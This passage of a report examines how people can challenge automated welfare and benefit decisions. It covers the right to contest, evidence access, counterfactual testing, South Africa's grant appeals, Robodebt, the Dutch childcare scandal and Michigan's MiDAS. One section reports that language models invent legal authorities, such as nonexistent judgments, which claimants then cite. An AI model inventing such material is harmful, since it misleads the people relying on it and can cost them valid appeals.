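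The 2027 review could find out which kind of mistake is more common by checking a few hundred results that assessors disputed and a random sample of others. A second assessor who hadn't seen the first answers would reassess each person. If the second assessor's answers led to a different level, the problem would be how assessors answer the questions, and better training or clearer questions might fix it. If the answers matched but a panel of clinicians still thought the level was wrong, the department would need to change the rules or let someone override them.

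### Budgets for disability support

A similar question arises in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* described the scheme as moving towards computer-guided tools that generate a budget after someone assesses a person's needs. Parliament amended the scheme's law in August 2026. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *The NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill 2026*, the changes make it clearer who can join, how plans are managed and how people can use their funding.

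Those aims are compatible with very different divisions of authority. An official might be allowed to depart from a generated budget or required to accept it, and a review tribunal might be able to set a new budget or only to order another assessment. Someone whose answers were accurate but whose budget was too small would gain little from a tribunal that could only order another assessment, because the same questions and formula would probably produce the same budget.

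## What a person needs to overturn a decision

Anyone who receives a wrong decision about, for example, a disability budget or a housing benefit needs a way to get it changed. Some legal scholars think the law should give people that power directly, so that they don't have to depend on well-designed systems and careful officials.

### The case for a right to contest

Danielle Citron, an American law professor, made an early version of this argument in *Technological Due Process* (2008). She reported that programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's public benefits system. American agencies usually make rules openly, with public comment, and give people a hearing when deciding individual cases. Citron argued that software makes rules and decides cases at once, without either safeguard working properly. Programmers change the rules when they translate them into code, without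 public comment, and hearing officers tend to assume that the computer is right. She wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind every decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the system's output.

Citron also criticised the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test because it compares the government's costs with the interest of only one person. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find out why a system refused a claim worth $2,000. If the same faulty rule has refused 500 such claims, $1 million is at stake, but a court that considers one claimant at a time will weigh the expert's fee against $2,000 and so undervalue the examination.

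In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to any regulation of the systems themselves. Such a right can be a precise rule or a looser standard, and it can focus on procedure or on what people are entitled to. For example, a precise procedural rule might give Joan's agency 14 days to answer her, while a looser standard would require an answer within a reasonable time. A substantive right might forbid the agency from counting wages from a job she has left.

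A fair way to challenge decisions may also help people accept the ones that go against them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that accuracy alone won't persuade people that a system has any right to govern them, and that they also need reasons they can follow and "a credible second look" by someone impartial.

The weakness of an individual right is that the victim has to do the work. Joan has to spot the mistake, find the form and collect her payslips between shifts at the hotel. The right also doesn't help with mistakes that nobody notices, which is why Kaminski and Urban want it combined with other regulation.

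### From notice to payment

A successful challenge depends on several things, and Joan can lose if any one of them is missing.

| What Joan needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice | She never learns that the agency has made a decision |
| Reasons | The letter says only that she doesn't qualify |
| Evidence | The letter says her income is too high, but not which wages the agency counted |
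| A forum | She finds the laundry wages but has nobody to send her payslip to |
| A standard for success | The reviewer rejects her payslip and won't say what proof would be enough |
| A remedy | The reviewer agrees with her, but the agency doesn't pay |
| Relief in the meantime | She wins after her landlord has evicted her |

If each of these worked for nine in ten wronged claimants, and the failures were independent, fewer than half would get through all seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48).

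Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, names five ways a challenge can fail: opacity, explanation without evidence, evidence without a forum, a forum without standards, and standards without remedies. These correspond to the rows from reasons to remedy. He thinks researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on opacity and neglected the rest. Joan can learn from an explanation why the decision was made, but she also has to find out whether it was correct.

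Stewart's list doesn't cover relief while an appeal is pending, which can matter most to someone with no savings. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because a person with nothing to live on can hardly pursue an appeal. Six years later, in *Mathews*, the Court allowed disability payments to stop before a hearing. Neither ruling would help Joan, because she is a new applicant and has no payments to protect.

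Her agency could make provisional payments to people who appeal. Suppose 100 people appeal over benefits of $600 a month, and appeals take two months. The agency would pay out $120,000. If 60 of them win, it owed them $72,000 of that anyway, so it risks only the other $48,000, some of which it may recover. It would have to recover the money gently, though, or the people who lose would end up in debt for having appealed.

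### Evidence and success in 168 cases

To find out how strongly evidence affects a claimant's chances, Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025. Thirty concerned government benefits, and the rest ranged from hiring to facial recognition. He counted a claimant as having full access to evidence if she obtained the system's inputs and outputs, plus either its logic or comparable cases. Success included a court victory, a settlement of at least $50,000 or a regulator's finding against the organisation.

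| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% | 17 |

Among the cases that had ended, 101 of the 109 with some access to evidence succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without it. A person also needs a claim that the law recognises. All six cases that failed despite full access were claims against online platforms, whose algorithms the courts had examined in detail. Stewart attributes these defeats to Section 230, a US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

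Stewart also checked whether good explanations helped. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no evidence, and all four lost. Claimants with evidence won more than 90% of the time whether the organisation had explained itself well, partly or not at all.

These figures don't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart writes that the pattern "almost certainly reflects selection effects", meaning that the cases in his sample aren't typical. Lawyers turn away people who can't prove anything, so many hopeless cases never start. People who get the evidence and find no mistake often give up before a court decides. Suppose 100 people see their files, 60 find nothing wrong and drop the matter, and 37 of the other 40 win. The success rate in court is 93%, but only 37% of those who saw their files win. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already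 look strong.

The way Stewart sorted the cases adds to the problem. He worked alone, and although he gave the same answer about access in 47 of the 50 cases he recoded two weeks later, somebody else might have answered differently. In borderline cases he recorded partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway.

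Some claimants without evidence may have lost for other reasons. Stewart's list includes three failed cases by Uber and Lyft drivers who had arbitration agreements, and these may have failed because the drivers had no forum to hear them. His records also contain discrepancies, though correcting them would not remove the pattern. One table has 13 finished cases without access instead of 11, and he discusses three failed cases as ones with evidence but lists all three as having none.

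Joan should be allowed to see the evidence regardless of the 93%. As Stewart argues, a person should lose on the evidence rather than for lack of access to it.

### A right to test the system

Stewart wants people to be able to test a system that has refused them, choosing for themselves which facts to change. Stewart calls this "counterfactual interrogation", to distinguish it from a counterfactual explanation, where the agency chooses which change to tell the person about. Joan would have 30 days to request access to a test version, where she could change facts about herself and see the new score, but not the code or the training data. The agency would have to use the version that made the original decision. If it hadn't kept that version, a reviewer would presume in Joan's favour.

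Joan scored 52 on her hardship loan application and needed 60. She could discover by running her own tests that the second employer was the fact to dispute, even if the agency had told her only that she needed longer in her job.

In Stewart's example, a 58-year-old job applicant changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71, past the pass mark of 0.60. The difference would give her grounds for an appeal, and the employer would have to justify it, but it doesn't prove unlawful discrimination.

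Tests can show which facts matter, but not whether the recorded facts are true. Joan still needs the payslip that proves she left the laundry. Testing would also add very little to her housing benefit claim, because she already knows the income limit decides it. For that claim, she needs to see the wages the agency counted.

People might use the tests to cheat, for example by hiding a second employer after learning that the model penalises having one. Stewart would limit each person to 50 tests and allow only licensed representatives to test systems that detect fraud. That is sensible, but Joan would then need a representative to challenge her fraud score. He also proposes publicly funded testing services and a standard set of tests that would run automatically on request. Without that help, the right would mostly benefit people who already have good advice.

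### When a decision deserves to be reversed

Once Joan has evidence, somebody has to decide whether it is good enough. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) try to define what evidence should count in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They hold the agency to its own aims and don't ask whether those aims are fair.

With the hardship loan, the agency wants to lend to people who will repay. Nobody can observe that in advance, so it lends when the chance of repayment is above a threshold, say 80%. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions, where 1 means lend and 0 means refuse:

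- The normatively correct decision is d* = y, where y is 1 if Joan would in fact repay and 0 if she wouldn't.
- The epistemically correct decision is d = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x stands for the true facts about her, p(x) is the real chance that someone with those facts repays, and τ is the threshold.
- The actual decision is d̂ = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise. Here x̃ is what the agency's records contain and p̂ is the model's estimate.

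A decision is normatively contestable if d̂ differs from d*, and epistemically contestable if d̂ differs from d. Suppose that of every 100 people with Joan's true facts, 85 would repay. The agency must then lend to her under its own threshold, so a refusal is epistemically contestable even if she would be one of the 15 who default. If only 75 would repay, refusing her is epistemically correct, but still normatively wrong if she is one of the 75.

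Ordinary explanations rarely establish either kind of mistake. Suppose an explanation shows that Joan would have had a better chance if she had asked for a larger loan. That seems backwards, and she may be right that the model is wrong. But the model could be wrong about people who ask for larger loans and still be correct to refuse Joan. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for three common types of explanation. Even if a person's intuition is sound, its conflict with the explanation shows only that the model is wrong about somebody with similar facts. Most models are wrong about somebody, so this is a weak reason to reverse a particular decision.

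### Joan's loan and three kinds of evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues think three kinds of evidence can justify a reversal.

**Equally accurate models can produce different decisions.** Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that start the process. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different results for some individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Suppose Joan really does have two employers, and the agency trains ten equally accurate models. One of them deducts 3 points for each employer instead of 8, so her score is 60 + 14 − 6 − 6 = 62 and she would get the loan. In all, she would get the loan under three of the models and be refused under seven.

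If lending to Joan is correct, seven of the ten models are wrong about her, and if refusing is correct, three are wrong, so a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. In general, the chance of error is at least the smaller of the two shares. This assumes that the recorded facts are right and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it picked.

The smaller share can never exceed half, so this minimum alone cannot show that a refusal is probably wrong. The minimum seems a better reason to have a person examine the application than to grant the loan automatically. Joan's case would be stronger if seven of the ten models would lend and the agency happened to be using one of the other three.

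**The recorded facts are wrong.** Joan has one employer, and her last payslip from the laundry proves it. With the correct number of employers entered, the agency's model scores her at 60, which is enough for the loan. This is the easiest argument to win, because to reject it the agency would have to doubt her payslip or its own model.

**The system left out something important.** Suppose Joan's record is right and all ten models refuse her, but she has a letter from the hotel promising full-time hours from next month. The model has no field for future hours, though they clearly affect whether she can repay. Freiesleben and colleagues call this overruling evidence. They prove that a decision-maker who uses additional evidence perfectly will, on average, make no more mistakes than one who ignores it.

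Real officials make mistakes with evidence, as most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did. Joan will also submit only the evidence that helps her, but that isn't a good reason to refuse to read the letter. An agency can let the official ask questions, such as whether the hotel has made promises like this before.

Her housing benefit claim is simpler because a fixed income limit involves no prediction. There are no rival models to compare, and the hotel's letter about next month is irrelevant because the limit applies to what she earns now. She can win only by getting the mistake about the laundry corrected. An agency that automates fixed rules therefore most needs an appeal process that can correct the facts.

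### Enough evidence to start a review

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, set a lower standard. They define a decision as contestable if a person has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence wouldn't overturn the decision. Joan's discovery about the larger loan might not get her the money, but it could be enough to make somebody look at her application again. That seems the right standard for a first appeal, since a claimant can hardly prove her whole case before anyone has reviewed it.

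They also allow for a moral objection that Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside. An applicant who would have got an interview if he were white, with everything else the same, has good grounds to demand a review even if the model predicts accurately.

However, it can be hard to find the right counterfactual. Huang and Grote point out that a model might reject an applicant who isn't white and isn't a man, still reject her if only one of those facts changes, and accept her only if both do, so someone has to test combinations of changes. Six yes-or-no characteristics can be changed in 63 combinations (2 to the power of 6, minus 1), which is more than Stewart's limit of 50 tests. Huang and Grote would also let people query a model a limited number of times, and suggest that caseworkers who know which questions are worth asking should help them.

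For plain data errors, they recommend the much cheaper step of showing people their records and asking whether the records are correct. Joan overlooked the laundry on her claim form, when she had no reason to think it mattered, so the agency should show her the wages again when it refuses her claim.

### Access to the source code

Some mistakes are in a program's rules rather than in a person's records, and an outsider may need the source code to find them. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the campaign group Civio was entitled to the code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio believed the program was turning away eligible people. The government had refused to release the code, citing intellectual property and security, and lower courts had agreed.

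Publishing the code suits a program like BOSCO, because experts can compare its rules with the law. If they find a faulty rule, everyone it affects has a reason to appeal. For a black-box model, Stewart's tests would be more useful. The code also contains no personal records, so Joan could read all of her agency's code, find no faults and still not know about the laundry.

Civio's legal fight for the code took years, too long for someone waiting for help with an electricity bill. Agencies could publish such code when they start using it, after removing anything that would create a real security risk.

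### An appeal that allowed no new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to around 8 million people. An automated system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases. According to Wits University, one test of income was whether the applicant had received any bank deposit, even if it was a loan or money for somebody else. Applicants could appeal against a refusal, but they could not submit anything new.

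Imagine a man with no income whose sister sends him R700 to buy medicine for their mother. The income limit is R624 a month, so the system refuses him. He could easily explain the deposit and prove it with a pharmacy receipt, but nobody would consider the receipt on appeal.

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants challenged the rules, and in January 2025 the High Court ruled in their favour. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Twala (2025) noted the government's concession that appeals allowed no evidence beyond the application form. He considered this too narrow and wanted appeals to allow new evidence and a fresh decision on each claim. The organisations had asked him to fix the regulation by deleting the word "not". Fasken's *Breaking barriers high court declares SRD grant rules unconstitutional* (2025) confirms that he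 required the government to let people present new information when they appeal.

The court also found the online-only applications and the automated checks unconstitutional. Approvals had fallen from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. That drop doesn't measure the system's mistakes, because the same regulations cut the income limit from R595 to R350. (The limit rose to R624 later.)

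The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the social development department's lawyer defended the appeals process, saying that the department tells people why it refused them, and that they can then correct the database concerned. The appeal tribunal checks the information in the databases to see whether an applicant qualified.

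This would help somebody whose record is wrong, but not the man with the R700. His bank correctly recorded that the money arrived, so he needs someone who can listen to his explanation of what it was for.

The department's lawyer also said that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month. That is a good argument for automating first decisions, but a much weaker one for automating appeals. The organisations' lawyer put the number of appeals at a million a month. If each appeal took ten minutes and each official worked 140 hours a month, the department would need about 1,200 officials to handle them. That is a lot of staff, but it isn't impossible for a grant that supports 8 million people. The department could also reduce the number of appeals by no longer treating every deposit as income.

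Cost was the Treasury's main objection. Its lawyer estimated that the wider relief the organisations wanted would add R93 billion to R109 billion in spending. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* gives a government estimate of up to R139 billion a year for expanding the grant as the High Court ordered. Both estimates are for a more generous grant. Reading a pharmacy receipt in an appeal costs far less, although each successful appeal adds R370 a month.

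Even when every step before the remedy works, approved applicants may not be paid. The organisations' lawyer told the court that 5% of approved applicants had remained unpaid for two years.

The judges had not ruled by 25 November 2026 (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). The government has extended the grant until March 2028, but it won't finalise the policy meant to replace the grant until the court decides. In South Africa, an appeal normally suspends the order being appealed. Someone wrongly excluded by the disputed rules since the High Court's ruling has therefore missed 22 payments, totalling R8,140.

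### How often people appeal, and how often they win

The organisations' lawyer also told the appeal court that 99% of appeals about the grant failed, which he called "a massive red flag". The appeal may only have repeated the original check, in which case the low success rate would not suggest, as it normally would, that the original decisions were good. He said that some sources put wrongful exclusions as high as 33%. If a third of the roughly one million appeals a month came from people who had been wrongly refused, a sound process would uphold about 330,000 of them, compared with 10,000 at a 1% success rate. Both percentages are the lawyer's submissions, and some of the million appeals may come from the same people appealing month after month. The government could settle the matter by having officials check a random sample of failed appeals against bank statements and receipts.

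Private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, part of the US public health scheme for older people, often require approval before treatment. The research organisation KFF found that in 2023 people appealed about 12% of denials, and that insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the denials they reconsidered. Australian aged-care reviewers also changed more than half of the decisions they ruled on.

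When a high share of appeals succeed, many people who did not appeal may also have been wrongly refused. Managers sometimes treat a high reversal rate as proof that the appeals process works, but it works only for the people who use it. Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims, 500 people appeal and 300 win. If the other 9,500 refusals are wrong just as often, another 5,700 people have lost money they were entitled to. The real number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. If only 5% of the 9,500 refusals are wrong, 475 people have lost money.

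Nobody can tell from the appeals alone whether the answer is nearer 475 or 5,700. People may not appeal because they accept the decision, or because they are ill, ashamed or sure that a computer must be right. The agency should investigate a few hundred randomly chosen refusals that nobody appealed, and pay anyone it finds was wrongly refused. It should also record why each successful appeal succeeded. If 200 of the 300 people who won had an old employer on their tax record, the agency can search every other refusal for that mistake without waiting for more people to complain.

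### Appeals that AI helps to write

Language models make it much easier to appeal. Joan could paste in her refusal letter, ask what it means and get a draft appeal in a minute. She might learn to ask for a breakdown of her income, as a good adviser would recommend. If people don't appeal mainly because they struggle with the forms and legal language, this could reveal many mistakes.

The same tools can produce an appeal that sounds confident but is wrong. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases from around the world in which someone relied on material that AI had invented, such as nonexistent judgments. Many of these people had no lawyer. A claimant who cites a fictitious case may distract the tribunal from evidence, such as a payslip, that would have won her appeal.

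Tribunals also have limited time. The president of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears workplace disputes, has said that AI tools are contributing to a sharp rise in claims. Suppose a benefits tribunal can hear 1,000 appeals a month and AI raises the number it receives to 1,500. After a year it will have a backlog of 6,000, and a new appellant will wait six months. Joan may lose her home while she waits, even if her appeal is strong.

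The additional appeals that lengthen a queue may still have merit. Tribunals could ask people whether they used AI and compare how often the two groups win, allowing for differences in their cases. If people who used AI win about as often as those who didn't, the tools are helping to expose real mistakes, and the government should pay for more hearings. If they win much less often, free advice before they file might do more good than extra hearings.

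Tribunals could also give people a short form for stating which fact is wrong and what proves it. Joan would need one sentence and one payslip, and using an AI would not improve her answer much. The agency could avoid her appeal by using the refusal letter to list each employer and the wages it counted, and to give a telephone number for somebody who can change the figures.

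## Who answers when a system wrongs many people

A successful appeal corrects one decision. If the mistake is in a rule that the agency applies to everybody, the agency can pay the person who won and keep applying the rule to everyone else. Australia's government did this for more than two and a half years under the debt-recovery scheme known as Robodebt.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, started the Robodebt scheme in 2015 to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. It moved the process online in July 2016. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Terry Carney, a law professor, made some of the first rulings against the scheme as a tribunal member in 2017, so he is not a neutral observer.

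### How averaging created debts

Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what employers had paid people over a year. The Robodebt scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the earnings people had reported to Centrelink.

Imagine a warehouse worker who earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses his job and earns nothing for the next 13, when he claims a benefit. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$150. (The benefit rule is invented.)

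| | 13 fortnights at work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| What he earned per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes he earned | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit he was owed | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit he was owed according to averaging | None claimed | A$425 |

He reported his earnings correctly and received the right amount. Averaging moves half his wages into the months when he had none, so he appears to have received A$175 too much in each of 13 fortnights, and the department demands A$2,275.

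Averaging gives the right answer for somebody who earns the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, and found that almost no recipients with earnings earned the same all year (ANU Reporter, *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). Many, like the warehouse worker, had also claimed for only part of a year.

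A government that says somebody owes it money normally has to prove the debt. Robodebt sent people a letter asking them to explain the difference between the two income figures, and if they didn't, the department could treat the average as accurate. The lawyer Joel Townsend told LSJ, the magazine of the Law Society of New South Wales, that this "effectively shifted the onus" of proof onto recipients. A recipient might have to find payslips from a café that had closed years earlier. In a pilot with 2,600 people, about 60% never responded, far more than the department had assumed.

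The department later announced that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20% its error rate. Neither figure measures errors, because the 80% included false debts like the warehouse worker's.

### What officials knew before it started

The system relied on a simple division by 26, and several officials understood it very well. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) sets out what they knew. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, advised that debts based on averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with ones that staff had worked out by hand and found that just over 95% were different.

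Misunderstanding played a part, since two of the officials who developed the proposal relied on a section of the law that allows averaging only in particular circumstances. But in January 2015 the experts at Social Services objected strongly, and Human Services responded by removing the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its brief to the minister, Scott Morrison. The version that went to Cabinet said the way of assessing income would not change.

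Staff who dealt with the public had no power to stop the scheme. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her managers in 2016 that the process could not gather the information needed to work out a debt properly. In January 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department. In the Commission's view, Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

Early in 2017, after weeks of bad press, the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, had officials add a manual step before the department calculated a debt by averaging. This brought a person back into the process but left the faulty method in place. In the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

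### Rulings that changed one case at a time

People did win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace a department's decision with its own. On 8 March 2017 it ruled that averaging a person's income was not enough evidence on its own to prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, so no court considered the question. The department accepted the ruling in that case but kept averaging other people's incomes.

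Hardly anyone could learn of the ruling, because the tribunal did not publish first-stage benefit decisions. Even Elizabeth Bundy, the official in charge of benefit appeals, admitted she had never read it, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Other tribunal members disagreed with it, and The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that 114 other rulings accepted averaging. One member's decision did not bind the next, so the outcome could depend on who heard the case.

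The Commonwealth Ombudsman could have exposed the problem in 2017, when he asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. Officials at first withheld the 2014 advice. They later sent it with a newer opinion that supported averaging, and falsely told him that Human Services had dealt with the earlier concerns. The head of Social Services, without checking, also assured him in writing that the scheme was lawful. The Ombudsman relied heavily on this assurance, and both departments then cited his report in their defence.

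The government received more warnings, including a draft opinion on averaging that the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services in August 2018 at the department's request. Social Services paid for the draft but never had it finalised. Under Australian practice at the time, the officials who had asked for advice decided what to do with it, and the Commission concluded that they had done nothing.

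### The lawsuits that ended it

Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, and the department recalculated it five days later. An agency that withdraws a debt can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. The Commission concluded that the government's strategy was to avoid a judgment on averaging.

This strategy makes financial sense for an agency. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. Dropping a typical debt when someone sued would therefore cost the government about A$2,000, whereas losing on the principle eventually cost it A$1.75 billion in repaid or cancelled debts.

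Deanna Amato sued in June 2019, and the government again tried to avoid a ruling. In March its lawyers had recommended getting senior legal advice on the whole scheme, possibly from the Solicitor-General, but the department took five months to ask. The opinion of the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, arrived on 24 September and took five weeks to reach the minister. In October a barrister advised that the government had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim. On 19 November the government announced it would stop raising debts based solely on averages, and eight days later the Federal Court declared Amato's debt unlawful. The whole scheme closed in June 2020.

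An individual case ended Robodebt, but only because a claimant with legal help persisted until the government's own lawyers advised that it would lose. The tribunal had ruled correctly in March 2017, but the department kept raising debts for another 32 months.

A class action, in which one lawsuit covers a whole group of people, began on the day of the November announcement and got money to people who had never appealed. The first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The group's lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission uncovered evidence not considered in the first settlement. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

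SBS reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the new money, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. They are less than a quarter of the people who received debts, though some of the others may not have been eligible. Late registration closed in May 2026. The lawyers expect to pay fixed amounts by March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, twelve years after the online system began. The government knew whom it had charged, so it could have offered each of them a fixed amount without making them register.

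### Findings without prosecutions

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, could compel people to give evidence, and it traced the main decisions to named individuals. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a senior official at Human Services, had set out to mislead Cabinet about income averaging, and that Campbell had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, although she called this an oversight. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask an obvious question about why the legal advice had changed.

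The Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which found in March 2026 that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Withnell intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison. It blamed the departments for his failure to spot the misleading advice, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’*.

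The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because their most important admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that an anti-corruption commission can force people to answer questions, and in return prosecutors can't use the answers against them. This arrangement probably revealed much more to the public than a trial would have, but made punishing anyone harder.

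A separate inquiry into breaches of the public service's code of conduct reported in 2024. According to SBS, it named Campbell and her successor, Renée Leon, but not the ten other public servants it made findings against. Both had left the public service by then. The Royal Commission had already asked for the law to make clear that investigators could examine former agency heads and formally record their misconduct.

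Taxpayers bore the financial consequences. The government had budgeted for savings of A$4.77 billion. The Royal Commission put the actual savings at A$406 million and the costs at A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million before the 2026 settlement. Recipients suffered far worse. Two mothers told the Commission about sons who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and the Commission was confident there had been other such deaths.

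### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents found it harder than Australian parents to get individual decisions overturned, because the highest Dutch court for such cases sided with the tax authority.

The authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents had to pay part of the costs themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the authority often reclaimed the entire year's benefit. Suppose a family received €12,000, owed €2,000 towards the costs and could prove only €1,900. Under a proportionate rule, the authority might have reclaimed 5% of the benefit, or €600, but under the all-or-nothing rule the family had to repay the full €12,000.

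The Council of State upheld this reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, a parent who proved almost everything could still lose. The Dutch parliament's 2020 inquiry report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the administrative courts as well as ministers, parliament and the tax authority. The legal scholar Maarten Bouwmeester, whom Carney cites on how checks fail in automated welfare systems, also points to complicated appeal procedures, a lack of legal aid and political pressure to be strict.

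The tax authority also used a model trained on past cases to choose applications for extra checks. The model treated whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which the Dutch data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its handling of nationality data. The model helped determine who came under suspicion, and fraud teams picked out others by investigating all the customers of particular childcare agencies. But the repayment rule, which officials and judges could read and understand, turned a small gap in a family's paperwork into a ruinous debt.

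Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised in 2017 that it had treated a group of parents unlawfully and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't act on the advice. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election, and its prime minister, Mark Rutte, formed the next government. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The state has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and offered each at least €30,000. Some have waited years for a full assessment of their losses.

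### Michigan's fraud findings

MiDAS, the Michigan system that wrongly accused thousands of unemployed people of fraud, made a mistake very similar to Robodebt's. It took the wages an employer reported for a three-month period and spread them evenly over the weeks. A woman who worked in January and claimed benefit in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages earned in March. The system then sent her a questionnaire, often to an online account she no longer checked, and could treat her failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefit, plus interest.

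In 2015, about two years after MiDAS began, the agency stopped making fraud findings without human involvement. It also re-examined old findings. Unlike appeals, this review reached people who had never challenged the accusation. But restoring human review fixed only part of the problem, because human reviewers had let many false accusations through. The agency also needed to stop spreading wages and treating a failure to respond as guilt.

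Compensation for other losses, such as bankruptcy, took much longer. Michigan argued that people could not claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution. The state's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2022, and Michigan then agreed to pay $20 million.

### Did responsibility disappear?

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We can fairly blame people only for what they could foresee and control. A machine that keeps learning while in use may come to follow rules that nobody wrote or could have predicted. If it then does harm, it would be unfair to blame its makers or operators and pointless to blame the machine.

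The argument may well apply to some systems, but not to these three scandals. Robodebt and MiDAS spread wages according to a rule that people had chosen, and Human Services had known since 2014 that its rule nearly always produced a different result from a proper calculation. The Dutch model learned from data, which makes it the best candidate for a responsibility gap, but people decided to give it applicants' nationality. Officials who say nobody could have foreseen the harm should have to show they looked for it.

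The older idea of the "problem of many hands" fits better. Political theorists use the term when so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. In Australia, one department had the legal advice and another ran the scheme. Cabinet had approved a description that left out the averaging, and later ministers assumed that Cabinet had examined the legal position. Each could blame somebody else. Working out who had done what took an inquiry with powers to compel evidence, which started only after a change of government.

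The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in 2019 that the person nearest an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame for its failures despite having little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Pilots, for example, may get the blame for a crash in which the autopilot handed back control at the worst moment.

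Robodebt's front-line staff bore some of the harm. They answered calls from desperate people, and one told the Commission of being diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder after hearing suicide attempts over the phone. But the official findings blamed their superiors, so Elish's idea fits the recipients better than the staff. When Leon asked in 2018 whether the scheme was lawful, her chief lawyer assured her that it was, because decision-makers could rely on the best available evidence and people had been able to update their information. By that reasoning, a recipient who hadn't found her old payslips was to blame for her own false debt.

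In Australia, responsibility could be traced to senior people, though most of them faced no formal penalty, only damage to their reputations. Blame can be harder to trace. The two Australian commissions looked at much of the same evidence but judged some individuals differently, partly because they applied different tests. Some newer laws name a responsible official in advance, which would at least make that person quicker to identify.

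### A letter that was not a decision

Before anyone can review an automated decision, a court may have to settle whether there was a decision at all. The court decided *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) on that question.

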